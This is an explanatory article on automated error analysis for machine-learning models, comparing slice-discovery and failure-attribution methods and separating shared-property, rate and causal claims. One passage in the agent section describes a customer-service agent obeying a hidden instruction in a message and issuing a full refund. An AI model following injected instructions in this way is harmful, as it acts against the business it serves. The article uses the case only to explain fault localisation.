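# Do automatically extracted error explanations reveal why a model fails? Causes, correlations and human validation

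## What an error explanation claims, and what counts as a cause

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a question about a photograph, into an output, such as an answer. Developers check it on test data, inputs for which somebody has written down the right output, known as the reference answer or label. An error is an output that disagrees with the reference answer, and the error rate is the share of test cases that produce an error. A developer who sees an error rate of 30% knows that something needs repair, but not what. To find out, people have long read a small sample of errors and sorted them by hand, which can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions, as Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues argued in *Errudite* (2019).

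Programs can now do much of this sorting. They search through a model's mistakes, or through the record of a single failed run, and produce an error explanation, which is a short statement about what the model's errors have in common or what led to them. Examples are "It fails on counting questions" and "the run failed at step 12." Whether anyone should act on such a statement depends on what it means, and the usual wording doesn't make that clear.

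### The "how many" example

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) begins with an invented example of five questions about pictures.

| Question | Has "how" and "many" | Has "ducks" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ducks are in the picture? | yes | yes | wrong |
| What are the ducks eating? | no | yes | wrong |
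| How many roosters are in the puddle? | yes | no | wrong |
| Do you see ducks in the puddle? | no | yes | right |
| Are there many ducks playing? | no | yes | right |

An analyst cannot choose between the two candidate patterns from the three errors alone, because "how" together with "many" occurs in two of them, and so does "ducks". The correct answers distinguish the patterns. The model got both "how many" questions wrong, but it answered two of the four questions about ducks correctly. The word "many" alone is not enough either, since the model answered one question containing it correctly. This is why Wu and colleagues insist that an analyst examine correct cases along with errors.

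A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share a stated property, and on which someone examines the error rate. One example is the set of questions containing "how" and "many". A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches for slices with a high error rate. The search is useful only if the slices it finds are coherent, meaning that the members of each slice fit one description a person can understand. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) includes coherence in its definition of the task.

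To say how badly a model does on a slice, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use the performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on all the data − accuracy on the slice

In the duck example, the model answers two of five questions correctly, an accuracy of 40%. Its accuracy on the "how many" slice is zero, so the gap is 40 percentage points. On the "ducks" slice its accuracy is 50%, so the gap is minus 10 points because the model does a little better there than overall. Johnson and colleagues also set a threshold, for instance 20 points, and count a group as underperforming only if its gap is at least that large. A gap of 40 points on two questions is almost worthless as evidence. More generally, *HiBug2*, a 2025 paper on slice discovery, links the number of cases in a slice to how reliably its error pattern will carry over to new data.

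### Three claims in one sentence

"The model fails on 'how many' questions" can mean any of the following, where P stands for the property in question.

- The sharing claim: these errors have property P in common.
- The rate claim: the model errs more often on everything that has property P.
- The causal claim: property P makes the model err.

An analyst can check the sharing claim using only the errors, by reading them and counting how many fit the explanation. The claim is easy to check but weak, since "ducks" passes as easily as "how many".

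To check the rate claim, the analyst needs cases with property P from outside the slice, including ones the model got right. Suppose a slice discovery method returns a coherent group of twenty photographs of stop signs in snow, all of which a car's vision system missed. The system may have spotted hundreds of other snowy stop signs, in which case snow is not a weakness. To test whether this happens, Johnson and colleagues showed slices to 15 people, asked each to describe where a model underperformed, and measured the model's accuracy on new images that fitted the descriptions. The number of images in a slice that matched a person's description had no significant association with whether the description was correct. A coherent slice is therefore poor evidence for the rate claim.

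No kind of frequency count is enough to establish the causal claim. Hedderich and colleagues write only that the pattern correlates with misclassification and "can indicate" trouble with counting. Their program's output doesn't mention counting; a person infers it, plausibly, from the words in the pattern. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) complain in *CB-SLICE* that several slice discovery methods find groups of errors without explaining their causes, and that the methods that do add a verbal explanation mostly take it from a separate language model with no connection to the model under study.

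### Cause, confounder and counterfactual test

A cause here is a factor that would change whether or how often the model errs if it were changed and everything else stayed fixed. The idea comes from theories that treat causes as means of changing their effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys. An intervention is a change made to see whether the outcome changes. One can intervene on an input, a label, the training data, a model's internal state or a step of a run.

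The encyclopedia's example is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so a low reading predicts a storm quite well. But anyone who pushes the needle down by hand gets no storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set instead of merely observed,

P(storm | low reading) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm).

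An error explanation drawn from test data gives an observed probability, such as how often the model errs on questions that contain "how many". A repair depends instead on how often the model would err if someone added that phrase to a question or removed it.

In this example, pressure is a confounder. In error analysis, a confounder is a third factor, linked to both slice membership and error, that makes the slice look like the cause of the errors. Suppose people ask "how many" mostly about crowded photographs, and the model misreads crowded photographs whatever the question. Then the rate claim is true but the causal claim is false, and rewording the questions would not reduce the errors.

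A counterfactual test can tell the two situations apart. The analyst runs the model again on a case altered only in the suspected cause. Such a change is hard to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention must be "surgical", so that any effect it has must pass through the factor under test. Changing "How many ducks are in the picture?" to "Are there ducks in the picture?" fails that standard because it removes the counting but also turns a question with dozens of possible answers into a yes-or-no question, which random guessing would get right half the time.

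Error explanations also differ in whether they concern one event or a general tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "The drought caused the famine" with "Drowsy driving causes crashes". "The run failed at step 12" is a claim of the first kind, and "counting questions make the model err" is a claim of the second. Evidence about a single case does not establish a tendency, and a model that tends to err on counting questions may still fail on a particular one for another reason.

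A failure can also have more than one cause. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) considers an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, whose run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Correcting either step makes the run succeed, so each is a cause. But an analyst who tests the steps one at a time will find each fully responsible, and the two shares of blame will add up to about 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's effect over the possible combinations of other steps held fixed. This assigns half the blame to each step.

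Which step counts as "the" root cause is thus partly a matter of convention. *HPFA* (2026), a method for analysing failed reasoning, defines it as the earliest step whose replacement could make the run succeed, while Shah defines it as the latest step at which deciding again still makes a difference. When a run has several such steps, the two definitions pick out different ones, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

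A suspected cause may still be real even if correcting it doesn't remove the error. Suppose a model miscounts the ducks and the answer key is also wrong. Correcting the miscount still leaves the case marked as an error, because the correct count doesn't match the key. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which a backup cause would produce the same effect if the first were removed.

### Where a cause can lie

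The cause of an error need not be in the model. There are five places to look, and each calls for a different repair.

| Where the cause lies | What it could be for "how many" questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Software shrinks the pictures until the ducks blur together, or the pictures are of a kind the model never met | Fix the preparation of inputs; hold back the model from unfamiliar ones, or train it on them |
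| The reference answer or the grader | The key has four ducks where there are five, or the grader accepts "5" and rejects "five" | Correct the key or the grader, and leave the model alone |
| The training data | Few counting examples, or many with wrong numbers | Add or relabel examples, then retrain |
| The model's internal processing | The model detects every duck but loses the total on the way to its answer | Change the design, or edit or retrain the faulty part |
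| An earlier step of a run | A tool cropped away half the pond before the model counted | Repair that step, its tool or its instructions |

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) has a shorter list: defects in the training data, in the model's parameters, and in the input at test time. The last category covers preprocessing mismatches and out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data or very rare in it. The list understandably omits wrong reference answers in the test data, since these can make a correct output count as a mistake but are not faults in the model.

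A case from Hedderich and colleagues shows how easily the places get mixed up. They took a program that picks out names of people, locations and organisations in text. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the dataset it had trained for, but only 0.61 on a second, more varied dataset called OntoNotes (F1 combines how many names the program finds with how many of its finds are right; 1 is perfect). Their pattern-finding program, PREMISE, returned 190 word patterns that went with the errors. One consisted of codes for left and right brackets, and pointed to a difference in preprocessing. "Wall" with "Street" pointed to a difference in labelling rules between the two datasets. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led to excerpts from the Bible that nobody had labelled. PREMISE presented all three patterns in the same form, as words that accompany errors, so the analyst could not tell from the form that the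 last group might contain no mistakes by the model.

Hedderich and colleagues then retrained the program on OntoNotes sentences chosen to contain the 50 strongest patterns, with five sentences for each. F1 rose to 0.67, while retraining on random sentences raised it only to 0.62. This is good evidence that the patterns as a set capture a problem that can be fixed, but not that each pattern does. For example, if the training portion of OntoNotes has the same unlabelled Bible passages, more of those sentences would teach the program to miss names it used to find.

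Reference answers can mislead in less obvious ways. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) discuss software that extracts facts from medical records. If the people who write the reference answers can read a patient's earlier notes but the software can't, the software will score badly for lacking information it never had, and the score will obscure where it really fails. A faulty reference answer can also inflate a model's score. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2023) found that for questions about the time on a clock, the reference answer was usually a placeholder for an unknown word, and a model that produced the placeholder got full credit. A search for high error rates will miss this problem because these answers are counted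 as correct.

Causes inside the model are the hardest to find, because in most models nobody can point to the part that represents "dark skin" or "five". Konforti and colleagues use a model that first predicts a set of concepts people can name, then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone, so an analyst can overwrite one concept and see how the diagnosis changes. The method applies only to models built this way.

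With agents, the visible failure and its cause often sit in different steps. Shah describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent retrieves the order, decides on a refund and makes the payment. Blocking the payment would keep the money from going out, but the agent made the decision one step earlier and would remain just as vulnerable to the next such message. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the responsible steps by replacing them one at a time and counting a step as responsible if at least one of three replacements turns failure into success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, and in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps qualified. For 354 of those repairs, a model predicted how the altered run would have ended, which is weaker evidence than running it,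 as was done only on the programming tasks. A repair also shows only that changing a step could have saved the run, and that step is not always where the run went wrong.

Some errors have no common cause. Patterson and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which share a cause so that one fix removes many of them, from random errors, such as novel misspellings, which have no shared cause. An analyst who accepts an explanation for a handful of random errors will waste effort on a fix that does not work. In the snowy stop sign example, a company might send cars north to gather winter footage or delay its launch in cold regions, and Johnson and colleagues add that the extra training may even make the model worse on other groups.

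### Confirm, refute, extend

After checking an error explanation, an analyst can confirm it, refute it, or leave it undecided. The recorded decision is the analyst's verdict. Confirming an explanation means recording that the evidence supports it, and which claim the evidence supports. For example, a performance gap on fresh data confirms the rate claim but not the causal claim. Refuting an explanation means recording evidence against it, such as a gap that disappears on new cases, or an error rate that stays the same when the suspected cause changes. The analyst should leave the explanation undecided when there are too few cases or the test is not sensitive enough.

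Extending an explanation means keeping the part that holds and adding what the program missed, whether a narrower group, a further condition or a cause. Hedderich and colleagues give an example from a model that answers questions about photographs. Some of the questions ask when someone took the picture, and from the questions alone a program could at best have reported the word "when". The researchers attached the correct answer to each question and searched again. "When" with "daytime" or "nighttime" was now associated with the model's correct responses, and "when" with "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime" was associated with its errors. The model had trouble telling one part of the day from another, which is much harder to do from a photograph than telling day from night.

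## How programs find error explanations, and what each method leaves out

How much an analyst still has to check depends on how the program found its explanation. A program that compares errors with correct answers partly tests the rate claim, while one that reads only the errors doesn't test it at all. Few programs look for causes directly. Most look for something they can compute, such as a short encoding of the data or a tight cluster of errors, that might reveal groups worth knowing about.

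The methods fall roughly into three families. Pattern mining looks for words or attributes associated with errors. Clustering groups similar cases, then describes them. The third family changes something inside the model and measures the effect.

### Word patterns that shorten a message

PREMISE, the program that found the "how many" pattern in real data, follows the Minimum Description Length principle, which says that the best account of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Hedderich and colleagues imagine a sender who tells a receiver which questions contain which words. The receiver already knows which questions the model got wrong. If a phrase occurs mostly in those questions, the sender needs fewer bits to locate it because there are fewer places where it could be.

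Suppose the model got N₁ questions wrong and N₂ right, and that a phrase occurs in n₁ of the wrong ones and n₂ of the right ones. Writing C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from N, the cost of locating the phrase is

bits = log₂ C(N₁, n₁) + log₂ C(N₂, n₂)

If the sender ignores the difference between right and wrong answers, the sender needs log₂ C(N₁ + N₂, n₁ + n₂) bits. In an invented example with ten wrong answers and ten right ones, each phrase occurs in six questions and counts as a single item.

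| Phrase | In wrong answers | In right answers | Bits, ignoring errors | Bits, using errors | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how many" | 6 | 0 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 0.005 |
| "ducks" | 3 | 3 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 0.69 |

Knowing the errors saves 7.5 bits on "how many" and 1.4 bits on "ducks". Even an irrelevant phrase saves a little, because using the errors can never make this part of the message longer. PREMISE therefore also counts the bits needed to state the pattern itself, and keeps a pattern only if it shortens the message overall.

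A pattern of several words can also save bits for a reason unrelated to errors. If two words nearly always occur together, locating them once as a pair takes fewer bits than locating each separately. This is one reason PREMISE needs a second filter, Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability that at least as many of a phrase's occurrences as observed would be among the wrong answers if errors were distributed at random. For "how many" in the table, this happens in 210 of 38,760 equally likely arrangements, or about 0.5%, which passes because PREMISE requires less than 1%. The "how many" pattern in the five questions about ducks and roosters would fail, with a p-value of 0.3.

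PREMISE starts its search from single words. In each round it tries adding a word, pairing two words, extending a pattern or merging two patterns, and it keeps the change that shortens the message most. It stops when no change makes the message shorter. It can also treat words of similar meaning, such as "color" and "colour", as alternatives, using similarities from a separate language resource instead of the model under study.

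Fisher's test is less reassuring when a program applies it to so many candidates. The data for Visual7W, a model that answers questions about photographs, contained 2,429 different words, which make almost three million pairs. Even if no pair had anything to do with errors, a 1% threshold could let through nearly 30,000 of them. Hedderich and colleagues make no correction for this and rely on the message length to remove false patterns. The resulting lists are short. On 28,032 questions, PREMISE found 29 patterns for errors and 26 for correct answers, while a decision tree produced 4,309 patterns. On artificial data with planted patterns, PREMISE recovered nearly all of them, even when a pattern's occurrences were split as evenly as 60 to 40 between errors and correct answers. But the planted patterns were associations, so this result doesn't show whether PREMISE can identify causes.

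PREMISE counts both wrong and right answers, so its output supports the rate claim, at least on the data it searched. It also reports patterns associated with right answers, which can be just as useful. For example, Visual7W did well on questions about who took a photograph, but the answer was nearly always "photographer", so a model could learn it without using the picture.

PREMISE can only return patterns made of the items it receives. If crowded photographs cause the errors but the data contain only the words of the questions, it cannot report crowding. Tagging the crowded photographs would help, but PREMISE also chooses patterns that keep its description of the data short. If "how many" and "crowded" mostly occur together, then once it has used one, adding the other may shorten the description too little for PREMISE to include it. It will keep whichever shortens the description more,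 which need not be the cause.

A more recent method, related to pattern mining, uses logical rules. *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, by Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, converts each image into a list of facts about the objects in it. A rule-learning program then looks for a rule that covers the misclassified images and excludes the correctly classified ones. Retraining the model on additional images made to fit the rules considerably reduced its misclassifications. The paper's running example is the "utility bike", which rarely occurs in the training data and also looks like a mountain bike. A rule that picks out utility bikes would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the rarity or the resemblance causes the errors.

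### Clusters with a description added afterwards

For photographs and X-rays, which contain no words to count, clustering methods turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases lie close together, and then look for regions with many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method of this kind that later papers often use for comparison.

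1. Embed. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits a picture.
2. Slice. Domino assumes that each case comes from one of several hidden groups, each with its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions. It looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, then returns those in which predictions and true labels differ most.
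3. Describe. Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then returns the phrase, from a list prepared in advance, that best matches the remainder.

For a single case, the fit with a group is

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × [P(true label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding, and the experiments use γ = 10. A high value favours groups with many errors, and a low value favours groups whose members look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest lowering γ when the groups seem incoherent. That is reasonable, but an analyst who adjusts γ until the groups make sense should not count their coherence as evidence, because the setting was chosen to produce it.

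Domino finds a group of pictures with a high error rate, then attaches a phrase to it without counting how often the model fails on other pictures that fit the phrase. The output therefore supports the claim that the pictures in the group share what the phrase describes, but only suggests that the model fails often on pictures that fit it. Johnson and colleagues exposed this weakness in their user study of Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot.

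To measure how often Domino succeeds, its designers created groups that they knew the models handled poorly. They trained models on data containing one of three planted faults and kept a model only if its accuracy was at least ten points lower on the affected group.

- Rare group: a subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- Spurious correlation: the label goes together with some other attribute, so the model may learn to use the attribute. A model that detects collapsed lungs may rely on the chest drain used to treat them, and then miss patients who have no drain.
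- Noisy labels: between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subgroup are wrong.

This produced 1,235 test settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the affected group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare-group settings, 41% of the correlation settings and 39% of the noisy-label settings. These rates are impressive given that Domino chooses from thousands of phrases, but an analyst who reads only the top phrase will usually read a wrong one.

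Even a correct description doesn't reveal which fault produced the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues show three seizure-detection models that do badly on young patients, each because of a different fault. Domino's descriptions mention young age in all three cases, but one model needs more recordings of young patients, another needs a correlation in its training data broken, and the third needs corrected labels. With noisy labels, some of the apparent errors may be correct predictions, since the test data come from the same source as the training data and may be mislabeled too.

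A model that relies on a correlated attribute tends to err in both directions, which may be a clue to the problem. For example, a model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs tends to miss them when there is no drain and report them when there is a drain but no collapse. Among the photographs, simply sorting cases by true label and prediction did better than Domino's grouping on the correlation settings. An analyst who suspects a correlation should look at a table of labels and predictions before reading any descriptions.

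Errors can have more causes than Domino's three. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical classifier with 95% accuracy that keeps failing on one small subgroup, even after retraining. The subgroup's labels may be noisier, the subgroup may differ from anything in the training data, an unrecorded circumstance may matter, or the model's internal representation may merge cases it needs to separate. The repeated failures are not evidence for any one of these causes over the others. The representation becomes the better explanation only if the errors persist with verified labels and controls for context, and then disappear when the model gets a richer representation.

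Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, adapt Domino's approach to text and test each group for 38 features, such as negation, sentence length and the nationality of the people mentioned. The tests find features that are significantly more common in the group. The paper presents this step as explaining why a model fails, though such features may not cause the errors. In one example, all the sentences in a group have a subject ending in "-ing", and the paper concludes that this is likely the reason for the errors. Hua, Jin and colleagues also improve the model by reversing its prediction on cases in an error-prone group. In a task with two possible answers, this raises accuracy whenever the model is wrong more than half the time on the group, whatever the cause. Better performance after this fix is therefore good evidence that the group exists, but it is no evidence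 about why the model fails on it.

### Who writes the description

Domino uses CLIP to choose its phrases, so Konforti and colleagues' objection to descriptions from a separate model applies to it. The phrases may describe something the classifier never used, and they may carry CLIP's own biases. For one group of women whom a face classifier mistook for men, Domino's phrase list yielded "man" and another method, Bias-to-Text, yielded "native", neither of which is a plausible cause of the error.

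The objection applies to anyone who reads the phrases as causes, but Domino's experiments show that an outside model helps group cases correctly. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own internal activity, the proportion of correct cases among the top ten in a group fell by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs.

The loss was much smaller in the correlation settings, probably because a model that relies on an attribute also represents it internally. So an outside model is better at finding a group that the classifier doesn't recognise as a group, such as a rare breed of dog, but it is a worse guide to what the classifier used.

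Several newer methods follow the same order of steps as Domino but have a language model write the description. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, builds its embeddings from the question, the model's output and a checker's result, so that clusters reflect how the model failed as well as the topic. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups the failures of AI agents, then has a language model compare each description with every failure in the group and with the most similar failures outside it. The program accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the outside failures it was compared with. This tests the sharing claim much more strictly than Domino does. But the comparison cases are failures too, so a description could pass even if it also fitted hundreds of successful runs.

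The choice of examples in the prompt therefore matters. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares several ways of using a language model to find failure patterns. One prompt contains only cases the model under study got wrong, with a request to describe what they have in common. Another contains both wrong and correct cases, with a request to describe how they differ. Only the second provides evidence about whether errors are more frequent in cases that fit the pattern, yet both can return identically worded explanations.

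### Errors with the same training examples behind them

Domino's groups are coherent if a person can describe them. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, that the errors in a group be "wrong for the same reason". It defines two errors as sharing a root cause if the same training examples pushed the model towards both.

The direct way to measure this would be to remove one training example, retrain the model, and see how its loss on a test case changes (the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse). Doing this for every training example is far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues use an estimate called an influence function:

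influence of training example a on test case b = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(b)

Here g(a) and g(b) are gradients, which measure how the loss on each example would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Two examples have a large influence on each other when their gradients point in similar or opposite directions, after H adjusts for how much a change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

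Each test case then has a list of influences, one for every training example. Because this list may contain millions of numbers, the method, InfEmbed, compresses it into a vector of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two cases' vectors approximates the influence of one case on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test cases by their vectors. For each group with low accuracy, InfEmbed also lists the training examples that most harm the model's performance on that group, called "opponents".

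Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on Domino's planted faults. The table shows the proportion of the top ten cases that belonged to the affected group, listing Domino's result first and InfEmbed's second.

| Planted fault | Photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.64 |
| Spurious correlation | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.65 |
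| Noisy labels | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.90, 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. On SpotCheck, a test using artificial images where a model can have several weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses, compared with PlaneSpot's 85%, but had a higher false discovery rate, at 15% compared with 7%. These tests measure whether a method finds the right cases, but they don't directly measure whether the cases in a group share a cause.

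A simplified version of the mathematics gives some reason for doubt. If one considers only the last layer of the network and leaves out H, two cases end up in the same group when this product is large:

(similarity of their errors) × (similarity of their internal representations)

In the simplest version, a model is "wrong for the same reason" when it makes the same mistake on inputs it represents similarly. This is a sensible way to group errors, but it is much closer to what Domino does than the definition suggests. The full method uses deeper layers and H, and can detect more.

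The opponents are the more original contribution, because they give the analyst something to inspect. In one group from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the model made mistakes on vine snakes and on analogue clocks. These errors have no obvious connection, but all the opponents shown contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. That resemblance is a good hypothesis for why the errors belong together, and a list of phrases would probably not have suggested it.

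In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a visual mark to all the mid-puberty hand X-rays in the training set and left the test images unmarked. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the opponents were training images with the mark. But the marked images were also exactly the ones labelled mid-puberty, so the opponents alone can't show that the mark was responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to work out which feature of the opponents causes the errors.

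An influence score estimates what would happen if a training example were absent. It therefore addresses causation, which a frequency count does not, but it remains an estimate because nobody retrains the model. The method also looks for the root cause of every error in the training data, so it lists harmful training examples even for errors whose cause lies elsewhere. In one group of 139 news articles, most were labeled "science and technology" but the model had classified them as business. These included reports on Intel's profits and Google's new search product, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels are wrong. If so, the training examples listed as harmful for this group taught the model to give the right answer.

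The low accuracy of these groups can mislead too. In the same news data, InfEmbed found a group of 45 business articles with 0% accuracy because the model had labelled them all "world", perhaps because they named countries. But InfEmbed takes errors into account when it forms groups, so it tends to separate misclassified articles from correctly classified ones on the same subject. The 0% therefore doesn't measure the model's accuracy on all business news that mentions a country.

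### Changing the model's own concepts

CB-SLICE avoids the auxiliary model by working with concept bottleneck models, which base their answers only on named concepts. An encoder estimates the concepts, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and a final predictor turns them into an answer. Overwriting a concept is an intervention on the model's internal state, not on the bird.

CB-SLICE first scores how strongly each concept affects the output on the model's errors. If c is the probability that the encoder gives to a concept, the score is

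score = (1 − c) × D(output with the concept set to absent, original output) + c × D(output with the concept set to present, original output)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In an invented example, the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.9 and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8. In the experiments, the final predictor receives each concept rounded to yes or no, so setting "medium size" to present changes nothing. Setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.3, which gives D = 0.58. The score is 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.06.

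If the encoder's confidence had been 99%, the effect on the output would be the same, but the score would fall to 0.006. A concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence can therefore rank below one that it predicts with low confidence. The formula also omits the concept's true value and the true answer, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a concept, not whether correcting the concept would correct the output.

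CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the errors by them. It then chooses which concepts to report for each group using a second score, which has the same form but measures how far changing a concept shifts an image's probability of belonging to the group. The reported concepts are therefore the ones that define the group. Their effect on the model's answer matters only in the earlier filtering, so they are not a list of causes in order of strength.

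The method still recovers known weaknesses well. The figures below are the proportion of the top ten cases that belong to the right group, for concept models whose encoder and predictor were trained together.

| Test | Known weak groups | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
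| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Digits 1 and 1 not coloured red, digits 2 and 2 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

These results are less general than they look, for two reasons. First, the lists of concepts already contain the attributes that define the weak groups, including the backgrounds behind the birds and the colour red. A developer looking for an unknown weakness cannot be sure that the list contains the relevant attribute. Second, a concept model makes different errors from an ordinary network. On waterbirds photographed on land, the ordinary network was right 75% of the time, and the two concept models were right 64% and 48% of the time. If a company deploys the ordinary network, CB-SLICE explains the errors of a different model.

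Konforti and colleagues also argue that, since the answer depends on the concepts, systematic errors "must originate" in the concept predictions. This doesn't follow, because the final predictor can get the answer wrong even when the concepts are correct. Their own results include examples. In MNIST-Sum the model has to add two handwritten digits, and pairs of 2s are rare in the training data. The encoder recognises both 2s, but the model gives the sum as 5. Both concept models got every such pair in the validation data wrong. Konforti and colleagues openly discuss these groups of errors and attribute them to rare combinations of concepts on which the predictor had too little training. That is surely the cause here, because they made pairs of 2s rare themselves.

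CB-SLICE is most useful when all the important concepts are correct but the answer is wrong, because the analyst can then rule out the encoder and examine the final predictor or the label. Neither PREMISE nor Domino can narrow down the location of such a fault.

When a concept is wrong, the analyst knows which intermediate prediction led to the error, but not what caused that prediction. In one MNIST-Sum group, the model misreads the right-hand 3 as a 2, which explains the wrong sum but not the misreading. Konforti and colleagues suggest that some handwritten 3s resemble 2s, which is plausible, but they do not test this.

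The Waterbirds example is harder. In one group, the model mistakes land birds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicts "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so the size error makes the misclassification likely. Konforti and colleagues add that the model classifies some 80% of land birds on water correctly, and infer that the background alone does not determine the failure. But the jointly trained model classifies 99.7% of land birds on land correctly, so its accuracy on land birds is much lower when the background is water. The background may even cause the size error. Waterbirds usually appear on water and are often medium-sized, so an encoder could learn to treat water as a sign of medium size. The water would then cause the misclassification through the size error. Replacing the background and checking whether the predicted size changes could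 test this, but overwriting the concept can't.

### Looking beyond the test data

All the methods described so far depend on the cases they are given. If a test set has no photographs of snowy roads, clustering cannot reveal a weakness there, and Wang and colleagues name this as a major limitation of InfEmbed. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports the same limitation for slice discovery in general and adds that a fixed dataset makes it difficult to isolate the exact factors behind a failure. It studies text-to-image models. A program can write new prompts for such a model and control their content closely, so FailureAtlas explores possible prompts instead of sorting a fixed collection.

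*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for vision tasks that involve individual objects in an image, starts from hypotheses about what might go wrong. It therefore depends less on whatever clusters happen to appear, but the list of hypotheses can also be incomplete. *GH-ESD* recommends combining automated discovery more closely with human reasoning. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) does this in a simple way for language models that classify toxic comments. The program picks a case, a person says whether it belongs to the error group, and the program uses the answer to improve its estimate of which cases belong. The person's answers settle membership in the group, so they address the sharing claim.

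*TRUE* (2026) comes closest to testing its own explanations. A language model compares the tested model's failed solutions with reference solutions, finds the step where they diverge, and writes a general description of the error. The program then adds the suspected difficulty to problems the tested model had solved and removes or simplifies it in problems the tested model had failed, recomputing the correct answer where necessary. If the tested model now fails the first set and solves the second, the explanation has passed a test that could have refuted it. However, this evidence depends on the quality of the edits, because removing one difficulty often makes a problem easier in other ways as well.

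## Checking that the described group really fails more often

Many slice discovery methods return few of the cases a model got right, which can make a group look weak when it isn't. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If the test data contain 200 such photographs, the model misses 20, and a method that looks for groups of similar errors may return exactly those 20. This slice is perfectly coherent, because every picture in it shows a zebra with people, and the model's accuracy on it is 0%. But if the model also recognises 90% of animals overall, it does no worse on zebras with people than on animals in general.

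The method leaves out cases the model gets right because it searches for high error rates, and omitting those cases raises the error rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore distinguishes the slice a program finds from the complete slice, which contains every case that fits the description. Models that do badly on the slice found often do not do badly on the complete slice. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and offers a separate program, SemSlicer, which gathers the complete slice for a description someone has already written.

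PREMISE avoids this problem because it also counts correct answers. But like any program that examines many groups, it can still find some whose error rates are high only by chance.

### What a wide search finds by chance

Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases everywhere, so that it has no weak groups at all. A program examines 200 groups of 20 cases each and reports any group with five or more errors. For a single group, the probability of this is

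P(5 or more errors in 20) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.043, summing over k from 0 to 4

The program will therefore report about 9 of the 200 groups, each with an error rate of at least 25%. The errors are real and the descriptions may fit them well, so reading the cases more carefully won't expose the mistake.

Now suppose that ten of the 200 groups are truly weak, with an error rate of 25%. Each has a 59% chance of showing five or more errors, so the program reports about six of them. It also reports about eight of the 190 ordinary groups. The expected share of findings that are false, called the false discovery rate, is therefore close to 60%, even though the program finds most of the real weaknesses.

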